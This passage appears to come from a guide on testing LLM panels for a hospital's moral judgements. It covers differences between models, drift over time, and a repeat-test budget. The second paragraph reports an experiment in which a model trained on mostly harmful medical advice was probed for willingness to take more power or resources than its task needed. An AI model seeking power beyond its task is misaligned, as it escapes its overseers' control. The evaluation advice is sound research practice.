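A result for three models may not hold for a fourth. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies weight moral values differently, and that each company's more capable models give answers further from those of humans. A new model may start with a different judgement about sacrifice, change its answer more easily in response to an advocate, or not respond to one at all.

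Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked whether it would take more power or resources than its task needed. With reasoning switched on, it answered about as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. If a hospital tested its panel with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money, the test results might no longer apply.

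The hospital should repeat part of the test regularly, even if the model and settings stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, in a model with a fixed version and its reasoning switched off, one component of the bias halved over seven weeks while another stayed the same to three decimal places. A routine check needs only the model in use and the panels with an advocate and a minute-taker, for a total of 40 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 720 runs, plus as many again for the control cases. The hospital should keep its dilemmas unpublished, because later models might otherwise be trained on them.
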